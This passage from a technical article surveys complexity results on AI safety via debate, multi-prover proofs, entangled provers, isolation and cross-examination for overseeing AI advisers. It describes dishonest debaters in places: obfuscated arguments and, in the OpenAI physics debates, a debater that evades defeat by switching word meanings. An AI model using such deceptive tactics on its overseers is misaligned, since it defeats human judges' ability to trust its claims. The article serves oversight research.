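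The honest debater still wins when a round is dropped, even though later moves may depend on it. She plays the missing round in her head and assumes that her opponent wrote a 0. Her strategy beats every opponent, including one who writes a 0 there. If $\ell$ is $a\log_2 n$, the number of rounds is at most $n^a$, and a table of the judge's reading plan is short enough to serve as the helper string. The result is an ordinary debate of polynomial length.

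Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives about 20 queries for an input of a million bits only if the judge's work fits into a circuit roughly as large as the input. With $n^3$ gates, it gives 63. Their conclusion that around 20 queries are enough however complex the problem is therefore too strong, although 63 bits is still very little to read.

However, if the answer depends on all million input bits, the judge must read at least twenty bits. The judge must be able to reach every input bit, and reading $\ell$ bits gives access to fewer than $2^\ell$ positions. Randomness barely helps, since a judge who may err a third of the time must still read at least $\log_2 n - 3$ bits.

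An older theorem seems to contradict this, but it limits only how much of the debate the judge reads, not how much of the input. In *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995) proved that a judge with $O(\log n)$ coin tosses can decide any PSPACE problem by reading a constant number of bits of the debate. The debaters encode their moves so that any error spreads over many places. The judge may still read the entire input, which for the engineer is the 60,000 lines of code that she has no time to read.

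Better lower bounds on how much the judge must read would also give lower bounds on circuit size. If $\mathrm{DQC}(f) \ge \log_2 n + 6$, the single-step check implies that every circuit for *f* has at least $8n$ gates. This would have been a breakthrough at the start of 2026. *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) gives the best known lower bounds for explicit functions as about $5n$ gates if the circuit uses AND, OR and NOT, and $3.1n$ if it can use any two-input gate.

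In November, a theorem by Weis in *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) gave an explicit function that needs on the order of $n(\log_2 n)^\eta$ gates, for some constant $\eta > 0$, which grows faster than any constant multiple of $n$. To improve on this bound through debate, someone would have to prove that the judge must read more than $\log_2 n + \eta\log_2\log_2 n$ bits, plus a constant. That is only slightly above $\log_2 n$, so even a modest improvement in lower bounds on reading costs would give a new result in circuit complexity. The method can't prove P ≠ NP, because every NP problem lies in PSPACE and so has a reading cost of $O(\log n)$, which can imply at most a polynomial lower bound on circuit size.

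### A judge with a fixed amount of memory

Debate can also help a judge whose memory does not grow with the size of the problem. Working alone and without coin tosses, such a judge can't tell whether a text has as many opening brackets as closing ones. *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error* (Gezer, September 2026) proves that a debate lets this judge decide any problem in P, using a constant number of secret coin tosses and with as small a chance of error as desired.

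Alice and Bob simulate a machine with several heads that read the input, and each of them makes some of the machine's decisions. At each step, Alice reports the symbol under every head. The judge can follow only one head and picks it secretly, so if Alice lies about a symbol, there is a fixed chance that the judge is following that head.

In an earlier protocol by Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz, the judge couldn't make the error arbitrarily small by repeating the simulation, because a lie that the judge missed could send the simulation into an endless loop and prevent further repetitions. Gezer lets Bob concede a run as soon as Alice lies. If the judge has noticed the lie, Alice loses the whole debate. Otherwise, a new run starts with a new secret head. For a machine with four heads, 35 runs and 70 coin tosses bring the error below 1%, regardless of input length. The judge can still get stuck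 in a loop if Bob fails to concede when he should.

### Private questions

In all these debates, Alice and Bob see each other's messages. In a *refereed game*, they are still opponents, but each talks privately with the judge, who decides what to pass on to the other. The game is a debate if the judge passes on everything, and double consultancy with private questions if the judge passes on nothing.

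Feige and Kilian proved in 1997 that a one-round refereed game is enough to decide any problem in PSPACE. The judge sends each prover a question, and both reply without learning what the other was asked. With polynomially many rounds, refereed games can decide exactly the problems in EXP. They can't decide more because the tree of possible conversations has exponential size, and an algorithm by Koller and Megiddo, cited in Gutoski's *Short Quantum Games* (2005), solves such games in time polynomial in the size of the tree.

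It is surprising that one round is enough, since sum-check needs many rounds to keep its random numbers secret until the prover has committed to its answers. *Competing-Provers Protocols for Circuit Evaluation* (Kol and Raz, 2014) shows how using two isolated, opposed provers makes the extra rounds unnecessary. The judge draws all the random points at the start and asks each prover for polynomials, wording the questions so that neither prover can tell where its answers will be tested. The judge then starts from a value it can compute directly from the input and works back to the disputed result. At each step, it tests one prover's polynomial at a hidden point against a value established in earlier steps. As in sum-check, a false polynomial almost certainly fails. One failure settles the dispute, because it identifies the liar and the theorem assumes that the other prover is honest.

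Kol and Raz also showed how adding rounds reduces communication. For a circuit of size *s* and depth *d*, a protocol with *r* rounds needs about $d^{1/r}$ bits, multiplied by a power of $\log s$. At a depth of a million, ignoring the logarithmic factor, that is a million bits for one round, a thousand for two and a hundred for three.

The same formula shows why the number of rounds separates PSPACE from EXP. Problems in PSPACE have circuits of exponential size but only polynomial depth, so messages stay polynomial in length even with a single round. For EXP the depth can also be exponential, and $d^{1/r}$ stays polynomial only if *r* grows with the size of the problem. The halving debate can't handle such a computation because the computation's memory may be exponentially large, and Alice could not write down its state at the midpoint.

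These results depend on the judge keeping its coin flips secret. According to *Class Description*, an online catalogue of complexity classes, refereed games in which the provers see the judge's coins can decide only problems in PSPACE. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that a verifier with a single prover never needs to hide its coins. The extra power of two opposed provers exists only if PSPACE and EXP differ. Almost nothing is known about games with an intermediate number of rounds, not even whether two rounds can do more than one.

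For the engineer, the one-round theorem means that two opposed advisers in separate rooms can in principle be as useful as two who rebut each other. But she would have to ask questions that don't reveal where she will test the answers, and the answers would have to be polynomials or something equally rigid. Two essays for and against the program meet neither condition. Feigenbaum also reports that if the prover arguing for "yes" forgets its earlier answers while its opponent remembers everything, the class grows to NEXP. A forgetful prover is much like a set of isolated copies that each answer one question.

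### What the debaters have to be able to do

Every one of these theorems assumes that the debater who is right plays optimally and has unlimited computing power.

Under optimal play, a debater who changes her answer loses. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she loses because she has given up on Alaska, even if Hawaii is the best choice. This rule is sensible if debaters always open with their best answer, but strange if they are still learning about the question.

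The computing power the debaters need depends on the problem. In the single-step check on $2^{20}$ gates, Alice and Bob need only evaluate about a million gates, which a laptop can do. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know the true count in every half that Alice offers him. The best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly $2^{n/2}$ steps for *n*-bit numbers, or about $10^{30}$ steps for 200-bit numbers. If Bob can't do the count and guesses at each split, his chance of following the false count to the end is $2^{-200}$, so Alice's lie almost always succeeds.

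Irving and colleagues call the link to PSPACE an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to reach the whole class. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out the same weakness, which is that the honest debater may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. When both debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can build an argument whose flaw neither can find. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem.

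## Theorems on provers who cannot communicate

Isolated provers, unlike debaters, don't have to oppose each other. Even if both want a false claim accepted, the verifier can catch them by comparing their answers.

### The clause-variable game

Two provers, A and B, claim that some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every *clause* in the formula. Each clause joins three variables or their negations with OR, such as ($x_1$ OR NOT $x_4$ OR $x_7$). The verifier picks a clause at random and asks prover A for the values of its three variables. It then picks one of those variables at random and asks prover B for its value. Neither prover knows what the other was asked. The verifier accepts if A's values satisfy the clause and B's value agrees with A's.

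If the formula is satisfiable, both provers can answer from the same satisfying assignment and pass every time. If every assignment fails to satisfy at least a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses, the provers pass with probability at most $1 - \delta/3$. *AM with Multiple Merlins* (Aaronson, Impagliazzo and Moshkovitz, 2014) gives a short proof of this bound.

B sees only the name of a variable, so a fixed plan gives B one answer for each variable. These answers form an assignment that fails at least a fraction $\delta$ of the clauses. When A receives one of the failed clauses, it must either give values that fail the clause or change at least one of B's values. If A changes a value, the verifier has asked B about a changed variable with probability at least 1/3. The verifier therefore catches the provers with probability at least $\delta/3$ overall.

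Before they are separated, the provers may spend unlimited time studying the formula, agree on any strategy, and share a list of random numbers. Each list selects one fixed plan, and every fixed plan passes with probability at most $1 - \delta/3$, so the average over lists can't exceed that either. The proof requires that B not know A's clause, since otherwise the two could pass every time.

The bound is exact. *Playing Games with Multiple Access Channels* (2019) explains that A's best response to a failed clause is to change one value and hope that B has a different variable. For example, three variables give eight clauses, one for each pattern of negations. Every assignment fails exactly one clause, so $\delta$ is 1/8 and the best provers pass 23 times in 24. Their chance of passing 109 consecutive runs, each with fresh questions, is below 1%. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, who use a similar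 test in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, point out that this kind of repetition works even if the provers talk between runs.

For a formula with a billion clauses, the verifier sends each prover about 30 bits and gets back four bits in total. But an unsatisfiable formula might have an assignment that fails only one clause, and the verifier would almost never notice. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem, from the early 1990s, solves this problem with a polynomial-time procedure for rewriting formulas. Satisfiable formulas stay satisfiable, while unsatisfiable ones become formulas in which every assignment fails at least a fixed fraction of the clauses. The game then catches a lie about any problem in NP with constant probability.

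### From one formula to NEXP

Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several isolated provers in 1988. In 1991, Babai and colleagues proved that MIP, the class of problems that such proofs can decide, equals NEXP.

MIP can't be larger than NEXP, because the provers' plan is a table that lists an answer for every conversation they might have with the verifier. The table is exponentially long, and a computer with exponential time can test it against every sequence of coin tosses the verifier might make.

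The other direction starts from the typical NEXP problem, a huge formula that a small circuit describes piece by piece. If the formula has $2^{100}$ clauses, the verifier can pick one by tossing 100 coins. But an assignment might fail only one clause in $2^{100}$, and the verifier has no time to rewrite the formula. Babai and colleagues solve this problem by combining a second prover with sum-check.

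An assignment to this formula is a table with exponentially many entries. The honest provers extend it to a polynomial that is linear in each variable. For a table with entries 1, 0, 0, 1 at the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the polynomial is $1 - x - y + 2xy$. If the last entry were 0, it would be $1 - x - y + xy$. At the point (3,5), the first polynomial equals 23 and the second equals 8. Changing one entry changes the polynomial at almost every point, so the verifier can detect an error by checking a random point, even though it would almost never find that error by sampling the table.

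The protocol restates the claim that the assignment satisfies every clause as the claim that a sum of squares is zero. Sum-check reduces this to a claim about one random point, which the verifier can settle by asking for the extended table's values at three places. The verifier must also make sure that the table comes from a polynomial of the right kind, so it picks random lines along which only one variable changes and checks that the values along each line change linearly.

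A single prover could defeat all this by making up the table's values after seeing the random numbers. The verifier therefore picks one of its questions about the table at random and also asks it of the second prover. The second prover has seen nothing else, so its possible answers form a fixed table, as in the clause-variable game, and the first prover risks detection whenever it departs from that table. If the verifier asks $n^c$ questions in a run, it catches a departure with probability at least $1/n^c$, and $n^{c+1}$ runs reduce the provers' chance of escaping detection to less than $e^{-n}$. Babai and colleagues attribute the whole jump from PSPACE to NEXP to the difference between a prover that can adapt its answers and one that must answer from a fixed table.

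Complexity theorists had suspected that isolated provers couldn't handle even coNP. The theorem also shows that a polynomial-time verifier with two isolated provers can check some problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve, since P is provably smaller than NEXP. This is not yet known for one prover, because P might still equal PSPACE.

Honest provers need to coordinate too. A formula may have many satisfying assignments, and two honest provers who answer from different ones will contradict each other. They can agree to use the alphabetically first one, but finding it may take more computing power than NEXP allows. For problems in EXP there is only one correct record of the computation, so provers who can run for exponential time will agree without such a rule.

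### How isolation replaces rounds

Two provers and a single round are enough for all of NEXP, whereas one prover in one round gives only AM. Feige and Lovász proved the two-prover result with a protocol that always accepts true claims and accepts false ones with exponentially small probability.

The sum-check example from the theorems on single provers shows how a second prover can save rounds. In that example, a prover claimed that a formula had four satisfying assignments when it had three, and the verifier had to hide the number 37 until the prover had committed to its first line. With two isolated provers, A and B, the verifier can send A all three of its random numbers at once and ask for all three lines. It then picks a round at random, sends B only the numbers from earlier rounds, and asks for that round's line. If it picks the first round, B receives no numbers. A has seen the 37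 and could send the fraudulent line $84X + 61$, but B has to choose a first line without seeing it, and the two lines have to match.

B's answers amount to the strategy of an ordinary sum-check prover, which succeeds with probability at most 3/101. Whenever that strategy would fail, A must deviate from it in at least one of the three rounds, and the verifier has picked such a round with probability at least 1/3. The provers therefore pass at most about 68% of the time, and repeating the protocol lowers this bound. Cai, Condon and Lipton used this idea to check every problem in PSPACE with two provers in one round.

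Keeping provers apart adds power only if the verifier asks them related questions. Aaronson and colleagues proved that if the verifier draws each prover's question independently, even polynomially many provers give only AM, which one prover already gives. In terms of complexity classes, an engineer who asks her two advisers about unrelated parts of the program gains no power from keeping them apart.

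Independent questions can still make the messages shorter. In one version of the clause-variable game, the verifier sends A a random batch of clauses and B a random batch of variables. If the formula has *n* variables and each batch has about $\sqrt{n}$ items, some variable in B's batch probably appears in one of A's clauses, just as two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. For a million variables, each batch has roughly a thousand items.

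### Provers who share more than a plan

Provers in separate rooms who cannot exchange messages can still correlate their replies in some ways. The CHSH game, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, measures how strong the correlation can be. The verifier sends each prover a random bit, and each replies with a bit. To win, their replies must differ if both received a 1 and match otherwise.

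With a plan and shared random numbers, the provers win at most 75% of the time. A fixed plan that wins for the question pairs (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) has to give the same reply to every question, so it loses for (1,1). Shared random numbers only let the provers choose among fixed plans at random, which can't raise the 75% limit.

Quantum entanglement raises the limit to about 85.4%. Cleve, Høyer and colleagues (2010) describe the strategy in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies*. The provers share a pair of entangled particles, and each measures its own at an angle that depends on its question. A uses 0° or 45°, and B uses 22.5° or −22.5°. Their results agree with probability equal to the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. For the three question pairs that require equal replies, the angles differ by 22.5°, so the results agree 85.4% of the time. When both provers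 receive a 1, the angles differ by 67.5°, so the results differ 85.4% of the time.

*Non-signalling* provers win every time. The definition in Ito's *Polynomial-Space Approximation of No-Signaling Provers* (2009) requires only that the probability of each of A's answers not depend on B's question, and vice versa. A hidden accomplice could meet this requirement and still win by seeing both questions, tossing a coin to choose A's reply, and giving B the same reply or the opposite one, whichever wins. Each prover's reply is then a fair coin toss whatever the other was asked, so neither learns anything from it about the other's question. No known physical system produces this correlation without communication.

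The verifier's power under each kind of correlation is as follows.

| What the provers share | Best result in CHSH | Two provers, one round | With more provers or rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan and random numbers | 75% | NEXP | NEXP |
| Entanglement | about 85.4% | RE | RE |
| Any non-signalling correlation | 100% | PSPACE | EXP (polynomially many provers, one round) |
| Free communication | 100% | AM | PSPACE (polynomially many rounds) |

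Provers who communicate freely are equivalent to a single prover, which explains the last row.

#### Entangled provers

A protocol that works against ordinary provers can fail if the provers share entanglement. Cleve and colleagues consider a 3 × 3 grid of 0s and 1s in which every row must have an even sum and every column an odd sum. No such grid exists, because the rows would make the total even and the columns would make it odd. They write these requirements as a formula with 24 clauses. The best assignment fails one clause, so ordinary provers pass the clause-variable game with probability at most 71/72, while entangled provers always pass.

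Sending B a decoy variable helps with this. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes a version in which B receives one variable from A's clause and another drawn at random from the whole formula, without knowing which is which. Entangled provers can then be certain of passing only if the formula is satisfiable. Ito and Vidick proved in 2012 that entanglement barely improves the provers' chances of passing in the protocol of Babai and colleagues, so entangled provers can establish at least everything in NEXP.

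Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) proved in *MIP\* = RE* that a verifier with two entangled provers can decide every problem in RE, including whether a given program ever halts. Their proof converts the program into a game that entangled provers can win with certainty if the program halts, and at most half the time if it doesn't.

"MIP* = RE" relies mainly on a method for compressing games, which turns a game that checks whether a program halts within $2^n$ steps into one where the verifier's work is only polynomial in *n*. The verifier does less work because the provers generate their own questions. It first tests whether they are measuring a particular entangled state in a particular way. If they are, their measurement results are random in the way the verifier needs, and neither prover learns the other's question. Applying the compression recursively removes the limit on the program's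 running time. The provers need more entanglement at each level, with no upper limit, so the result doesn't show what an engineer could do with two real advisers.

#### Why power does not simply fall

Extra correlation never lowers the provers' best chance of winning a given game, and it makes some false claims defensible. But a protocol has to be complete as well as sound, and honest provers can use the correlation too, so some true claims become provable for the first time. Ji and colleagues write that correlation "cuts both ways". *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) explains that more capable provers let the verifier set harder tasks.

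The classes in the table also reflect how hard it is to calculate the provers' best chance of winning. For provers who share only a plan, this means searching through exponentially long tables of answers, which gives NEXP. For entangled provers, a computer can try larger and larger entangled states until it finds a strategy that wins often enough. If there isn't one, the search never ends, which is allowed for problems in RE.

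Non-signalling strategies are much simpler to search. The restriction on them is a list of linear equations, so finding the best one is a linear program of exponential size, which a computer can solve in exponential time. A verifier with non-signalling provers therefore can't decide any problem outside EXP. For two provers and one round, Ito found that the program has a special form, which allows a fast parallel algorithm to solve it approximately. That algorithm can be converted into an ordinary one that needs only polynomial memory, which lowers the upper limit to PSPACE. Ito, Kobayashi and Matsumoto had already shown that Cai, Condon and Lipton's protocol remains sound against two non-signalling provers, so two such provers reach this limit.

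More provers help because the restriction then covers every group of them, so the joint answers of any group must reveal nothing about the questions to the rest. Kalai, Raz and Rothblum showed in *How to Delegate Computations* that polynomially many provers are enough for all of EXP. Holden and Kalai (2019) proved in *Non-Signaling Proofs with O(√log n) Provers are in PSPACE* that up to about $\sqrt{\log n}$ provers are no better than two if the verifier's error must be negligible. Their theorem doesn't exclude a three-prover protocol for EXP whose verifier errs a third of the time.

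Allowing slightly more correlation between entangled provers lets the verifier decide some new problems but prevents it from deciding others. Physicists also use a slightly more permissive model of entanglement, the commuting-operator model, which allows every correlation of the usual model and some others. Lin (2025) proved in *MIP^co = coRE* that under this model the verifier can decide exactly the problems whose "no" answers some program eventually confirms. The question of whether a program runs forever is now among them, but the halting problem no longer is.

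### Asking many questions at once

A verifier can reduce its error by repeating a protocol, but repeating it in sequence adds back the rounds that isolation saved. It could instead send each prover all its questions in one batch, but each prover would then see its whole batch before answering anything.

Uriel Feige found a game in which this makes repetition useless. The verifier gives each prover a private random bit. To win, both must name the same prover and state that prover's bit. If they agree in advance to name A, A knows the bit and B has to guess it, so they win half the time, and no strategy does better.

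Now the verifier plays the game twice at once, so each prover receives two bits. The provers can still win both games half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the games were independent. They agree in advance to name A in the first game and B in the second. A states its own first bit in both games, and B states its own second bit in both. If those two bits are equal, which happens half the time, both provers state the correct bit in both games and win both. Otherwise they lose both.

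Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that this can't go on forever. In any game with two provers who can't win with certainty, the chance of winning *k* copies at once falls exponentially as *k* grows. As Aaronson and colleagues state the theorem, in a form that includes a later improvement by Holenstein, provers who lose one copy with probability at least $\varepsilon$ win all *k* with probability at most

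$$(1 - \varepsilon^3)^{\Omega(k/\log(|A||B|))},$$

where $|A|$ and $|B|$ are the numbers of possible answers and $\Omega$ hides a constant factor.

Better bounds exist for games like the clause-variable game, where A's answer leaves B only one acceptable reply. Anup Rao's bound for such games implies that the provers win all *k* copies with probability at most $(1 - \varepsilon^2/16)^k$. In the example with eight clauses, $\varepsilon$ is 1/24. To guarantee an error below 1%, the verifier would have to send each prover about 42,000 questions in one batch, compared with 109 in sequence. The number needed for this formula may be much lower, but a verifier that relies on Rao's bound has to send all 42,000. One round is enough for every problem in NEXP, but extra rounds can still save a lot of work.

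The theory is less complete for other kinds of provers. With more than two ordinary provers, nobody knows how fast repetition reduces the error in general. Holden and Kalai report that repetition reduces the error for two non-signalling provers, but that Holmgren and Yang found games with more provers in which it doesn't. Lin notes that for two entangled provers, the best general bound on the error falls only polynomially. Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the game before they repeat it. In the changed game, a prover gets a blank question with some probability and the verifier then accepts any answer, which makes it harder for the provers to link the copies.

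### How to keep provers apart

All these theorems assume that the provers are isolated, and someone has to enforce that. Putting the provers in separate rooms works only if no information passes between the rooms. Babai and colleagues note that a prover could learn something about the other's answers even from when the verifier sends a message, so they fix the order and timing of all messages in advance.

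Physicists have used the speed-of-light limit to enforce isolation. If two provers are far enough apart and have to answer quickly enough, no signal can travel between them in time. Alikhani and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs*, with two verifiers that each questioned a nearby prover. They placed the two verifier-prover pairs 60 metres apart in one experiment and 400 metres in another, distances that light covers in about 0.2 and 1.3 microseconds. Both experiments used off-the-shelf equipment, and a proof took about a second.

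The provers claimed to know how to colour the nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes had the same colour. Beforehand, they split each node's colour into two random labels that add up to the colour modulo 3. Each verifier picked a link and asked its prover for either the first or the second labels of the two nodes. If both verifiers asked for the same labels of the same nodes, the answers had to match. If one asked for the first labels and the other for the second labels of the same nodes, they could add the labels and check that the two colours differed. One label alone reveals nothing about a colour, so the proof is *zero-knowledge*, meaning the verifiers learn that a colouring exists but not what it is.

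This method doesn't depend on any code being hard to break. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs with unconditional security* (2025) develops it further, with a protocol for the same colouring problem whose number of rounds grows only linearly with the size of the network.

Isolating provers by distance is practical only if they answer almost instantly. If a prover needs a second to answer, the other would have to be at least 300,000 kilometres away, more than three quarters of the distance to the Moon. Distance also doesn't stop the provers from sharing entangled particles prepared beforehand, so the protocol has to be sound against entanglement.

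Encryption offers a way to isolate provers that run on the same machine. Biehl, Meyer and Wetzel suggested that the verifier could encrypt each prover's question under a separate key and send all of them to one machine, which computes each prover's answer without decrypting the question. It can do this with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, or with private information retrieval, which lets someone look up a database entry without revealing which one.

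The machine holds all the encrypted questions at once, so its answer to one may depend on the ciphertexts of the others. But if the distribution of one prover's answers changed noticeably with another prover's question, someone could use those answers to learn about the encrypted question, which would break the encryption. Encryption therefore enforces the non-signalling restriction, up to a negligible error, but doesn't guarantee anything stronger. A protocol that is sound only against provers with a shared plan may fail when one machine answers for all of them.

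For this reason, Kalai and colleagues built a protocol for polynomially many provers that is sound against every non-signalling strategy, and then encrypted it. The result lets a weak verifier check, in one round, a long deterministic computation done by a single untrusted machine. If the computation takes *t* steps on an input of length *n*, the machine's work is polynomial in *t*, while the verifier's is about *n* times a power of $\log t$. The method covers deterministic computations, in line with EXP, but not all of NEXP. It also relies on the machine being unable to break the encryption, because a machine that could break it could read every question and coordinate all its answers, like a single prover.

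## Theorems when human judgment is a black box

The claims program also writes a letter to every customer whose claim it refuses. Suppose the specification requires these letters to be fair. A computer can test whether the program pays a particular claim twice, but it can't test whether a letter is fair. Nobody can write the engineer's judgment of fairness down as a formula, so someone has to show her the letter and ask.

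In complexity theory, an *oracle* is a black box that answers questions but can't be inspected. If human judgment is modeled as an oracle, a task that depends on it becomes an ordinary program that, at certain steps, sends the oracle a question and gets back one bit. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract, where human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. The oracle can also stand for a database, such as the web.

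A theorem *relativises* if it still holds when every party has the same oracle. The provers get the oracle too, so the model assumes the AI systems can predict how the engineer would judge any letter.

Theorists often study a *random oracle*, a fixed table that lists an answer, chosen by coin toss, to every possible question. It represents a bad case, in which no answer gives any information about another. Human judgment isn't random, since someone who finds one letter fair will usually approve a near copy.

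### Why the algebraic proofs fail

At the end of sum-check, the verifier evaluates a formula at random numbers, as with $p(37, 20, 60)$ in the earlier example. This works because AND and OR have versions that accept any number, but the engineer's judgment has no such version.

Suppose two bits describe a letter: *x* is 1 if it gives a reason for the refusal, and *y* is 1 if it explains how to appeal. The engineer can judge all four possible letters, but no letter corresponds to $x = 37$ and $y = 20$. The verifier could try to assign that point a value using a polynomial that matches her four verdicts. If she approves only the letter that does both, the polynomial is $xy$, which equals 33 at that point (modulo 101). If she also approves the letter that gives a reason but doesn't explain how to appeal, the polynomial is $x$, which equals 37. A verifier that has asked her about only the other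 three letters can't tell which value is right. With 100 bits there are $2^{100}$ possible letters, and the value at a random point normally depends on her verdicts on all of them.

The proof that two isolated provers reach NEXP also turns a formula into a polynomial, so it fails at the same step.

No protocol can get around this. Suppose a prover claims that the engineer would approve all $2^{100}$ letters. If the claim is true, a complete protocol must let some prover convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3. Then change her verdict on one letter, picked at random. The claim is now false, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as before, and the verifier will notice only if it asks her about that letter. Even with a million questions, the chance of this is below $10^{-24}$. The verifier therefore accepts a false claim almost two times in three, so the protocol isn't sound.

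Adding more provers with the same goal doesn't help, whether they are isolated or share entangled particles, because they can all behave as before.

Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that the limitation also holds for random oracles. With probability 1, there are problems in PSPACE relative to a random oracle that no single prover can prove to a polynomial-time verifier. A random table rejects about half of all letters, so the hidden exception must be rarer, such as a block of 100 letters that are all rejected. With a random oracle, two isolated provers with a shared goal likewise cannot prove every problem in NEXP.

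Chen and colleagues cite these results as the motivation for much of the work on debate. Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues at AISI draw a rule of thumb from them that a theorem about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. One exception is when the verifier is a fixed algorithm, as in the earlier experiment on greatest common divisors. No human judgment is involved there, so the algebra works. Relativising is also not sufficient, because a debater may be unable to find the flaw in an argument.

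### What an opponent restores

Bob, the opponent, makes the claim about $2^{100}$ letters easy to check by naming the one letter that the engineer would reject. She then reads that letter.

Longer debates still work for the same reason. In the debate about a quantified formula, the players set every variable to true or false, so the judge evaluates the formula only for values where all its questions make sense. If the formula contains questions for the engineer, the judge asks her the few that come up. Debate therefore still decides every problem in PSPACE, whatever the oracle. The proof needs no change because it doesn't depend on what is inside the formula.

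According to Brown-Cohen and Irving in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the judge may need to ask a human only a constant number of questions, however long the computation is. The honest debater's work exceeds the work required for the computation by at most a logarithmic factor.

### Cross-examination

Debate has trouble with arguments too big to write down, and people run into a version of this problem quite quickly. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) describe debates that their team at OpenAI ran in late 2019 on tricky physics questions. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading, but the dishonest debater kept avoiding defeat by being vague.

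One question was about a block of ice with an air bubble inside, floating in a full tub. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that water spills. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make water spill, but there is no increase. Whichever step the honest debater attacked, the dishonest one switched to the meaning that made that step true. The honest debater could try to explain the switch in the 250 characters allowed, but this didn't work reliably.

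Cross-examination was their remedy. The honest debater puts a question to a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent wrote the claim: does "displacement" here include the air? The copy doesn't know which step is about to come under attack. If it answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the conclusion that water spills. If it answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes up almost none of the judge's time. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the word "cross-examination" for something else, the single-step check.)

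Nobody can copy a human debater, so Barnes and colleagues approximated the rule by backtracking. If a debater gave an answer that the other hadn't expected, they returned to the earlier round, fixed the answer and replayed the debate from there. This relied on good faith, since a losing debater could keep asking to go back. They found the method promising on several physics questions, but they support this with worked examples, not measured accuracy.

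#### The proof for NEXP

Suppose Alice claims that some assignment satisfies a formula with $2^{1000}$ clauses of three variables each. A small circuit, which may include questions for the engineer, takes a 1,000-bit index and outputs the corresponding clause. Alice can't write her assignment down, because it may have more entries than the universe has atoms.

The debate has four steps:

1. Alice claims that the formula is satisfiable.
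2. Bob names a clause by giving its 1,000-bit index.
3. The judge runs the circuit on that index to find the clause's three variables, and asks three copies of Alice for one value each. The copies date from before Bob's move, and each sees only the name of its own variable.
4. Alice wins if the three values satisfy the clause. Otherwise Bob wins.

Since every copy of Alice starts in the same state and sees only a variable's name, her answers form a fixed assignment of one value per variable, which she never has to write out. If the formula is satisfiable, she answers from a satisfying assignment and wins whichever clause Bob names. If it isn't, her assignment fails at least one clause, and Bob names a clause that it fails.

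Babai and colleagues needed polynomials because a verifier that picked clauses at random would almost never find the failed one. Here Bob knows where the error is, so the proof needs no polynomials and works with any oracle. Alice has the role of the forgetful prover in the result Feigenbaum reports.

Alice might try to avoid losing by having each copy randomize its answers independently. The judge can stop this by asking ten copies about each of the three variables in the clause Bob names, and ruling against her if any two disagree about a variable. The more likely answers for all the variables form an assignment, so Bob can name a clause that this assignment fails. Alice then survives only if all ten copies give the less likely answer for at least one of the clause's variables. The chance of this is at most 3/1,024, or about 0.3%. If Alice has a satisfying assignment, her copies answer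 consistently and she always passes.

A secret shared by the copies would be more dangerous. In the earlier formula with three variables and eight clauses, every assignment fails exactly one clause. If Alice picked an assignment at random and only her copies knew which, Bob would have a one-in-eight chance of naming the failed clause. The proof therefore needs Bob to know Alice's plan. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does because the two debaters are copies of the same model. A reader objected that each copy could work only on its own side of the case and not know what the other was thinking. The reply was that the debaters could share internal computations as well as weights.

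This creates another difficulty, because each debater must now coordinate with its own copies while staying unpredictable to the opponent, which is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and a team loses if its members choose different moves. Opponents can predict any move a team settles on, but teammates who choose at random match only a third of the time. The researchers suspect that such games have no equilibrium, which could make training unstable.

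Cross-examination also helps with long computations whose memory is too large to write down. The halving debate fails on these because many different states fit a short summary of the memory, so the honest debater can't tell which half of the computation to attack. Barnes and colleagues compare a vague phrase such as "the iceberg's displacement" to such a summary. With cross-examination, Bob names a step and a memory cell where her account goes wrong, and the judge asks her copies for the few values that the step involves.

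### How many provers each class needs

The non-relativising results in this table hold for ordinary computations. Those in the last column hold with any oracle.

| Class | Without relativisation | With relativisation |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover | Two opposed provers |
| NEXP | Two isolated provers, who may share a goal | Two opposed provers with cross-examination |
| RE | Two isolated provers who share entanglement | Two opposed provers with pointers into a table of unlimited size |

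In every row, the result relativises only if the provers oppose each other. This is a stronger assumption than it may seem, because the protocols in the last column protect the judge only if the debater who is right plays well, whereas those in the middle column protect the judge even if both isolated provers are hostile.

A *pointer* is a token that stands for a place in a table. If Alice claims that a program halts, her table has one row for each step of the program and one column for each memory cell. The table can be so large that even the address of a cell is too long for the judge to read, so Bob gives the judge a pointer to a faulty cell. The judge uses it to check the cell's value against the neighbouring cells in the row above. This result is only of theoretical interest because no real computer has unlimited memory.

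### Other oversight proposals

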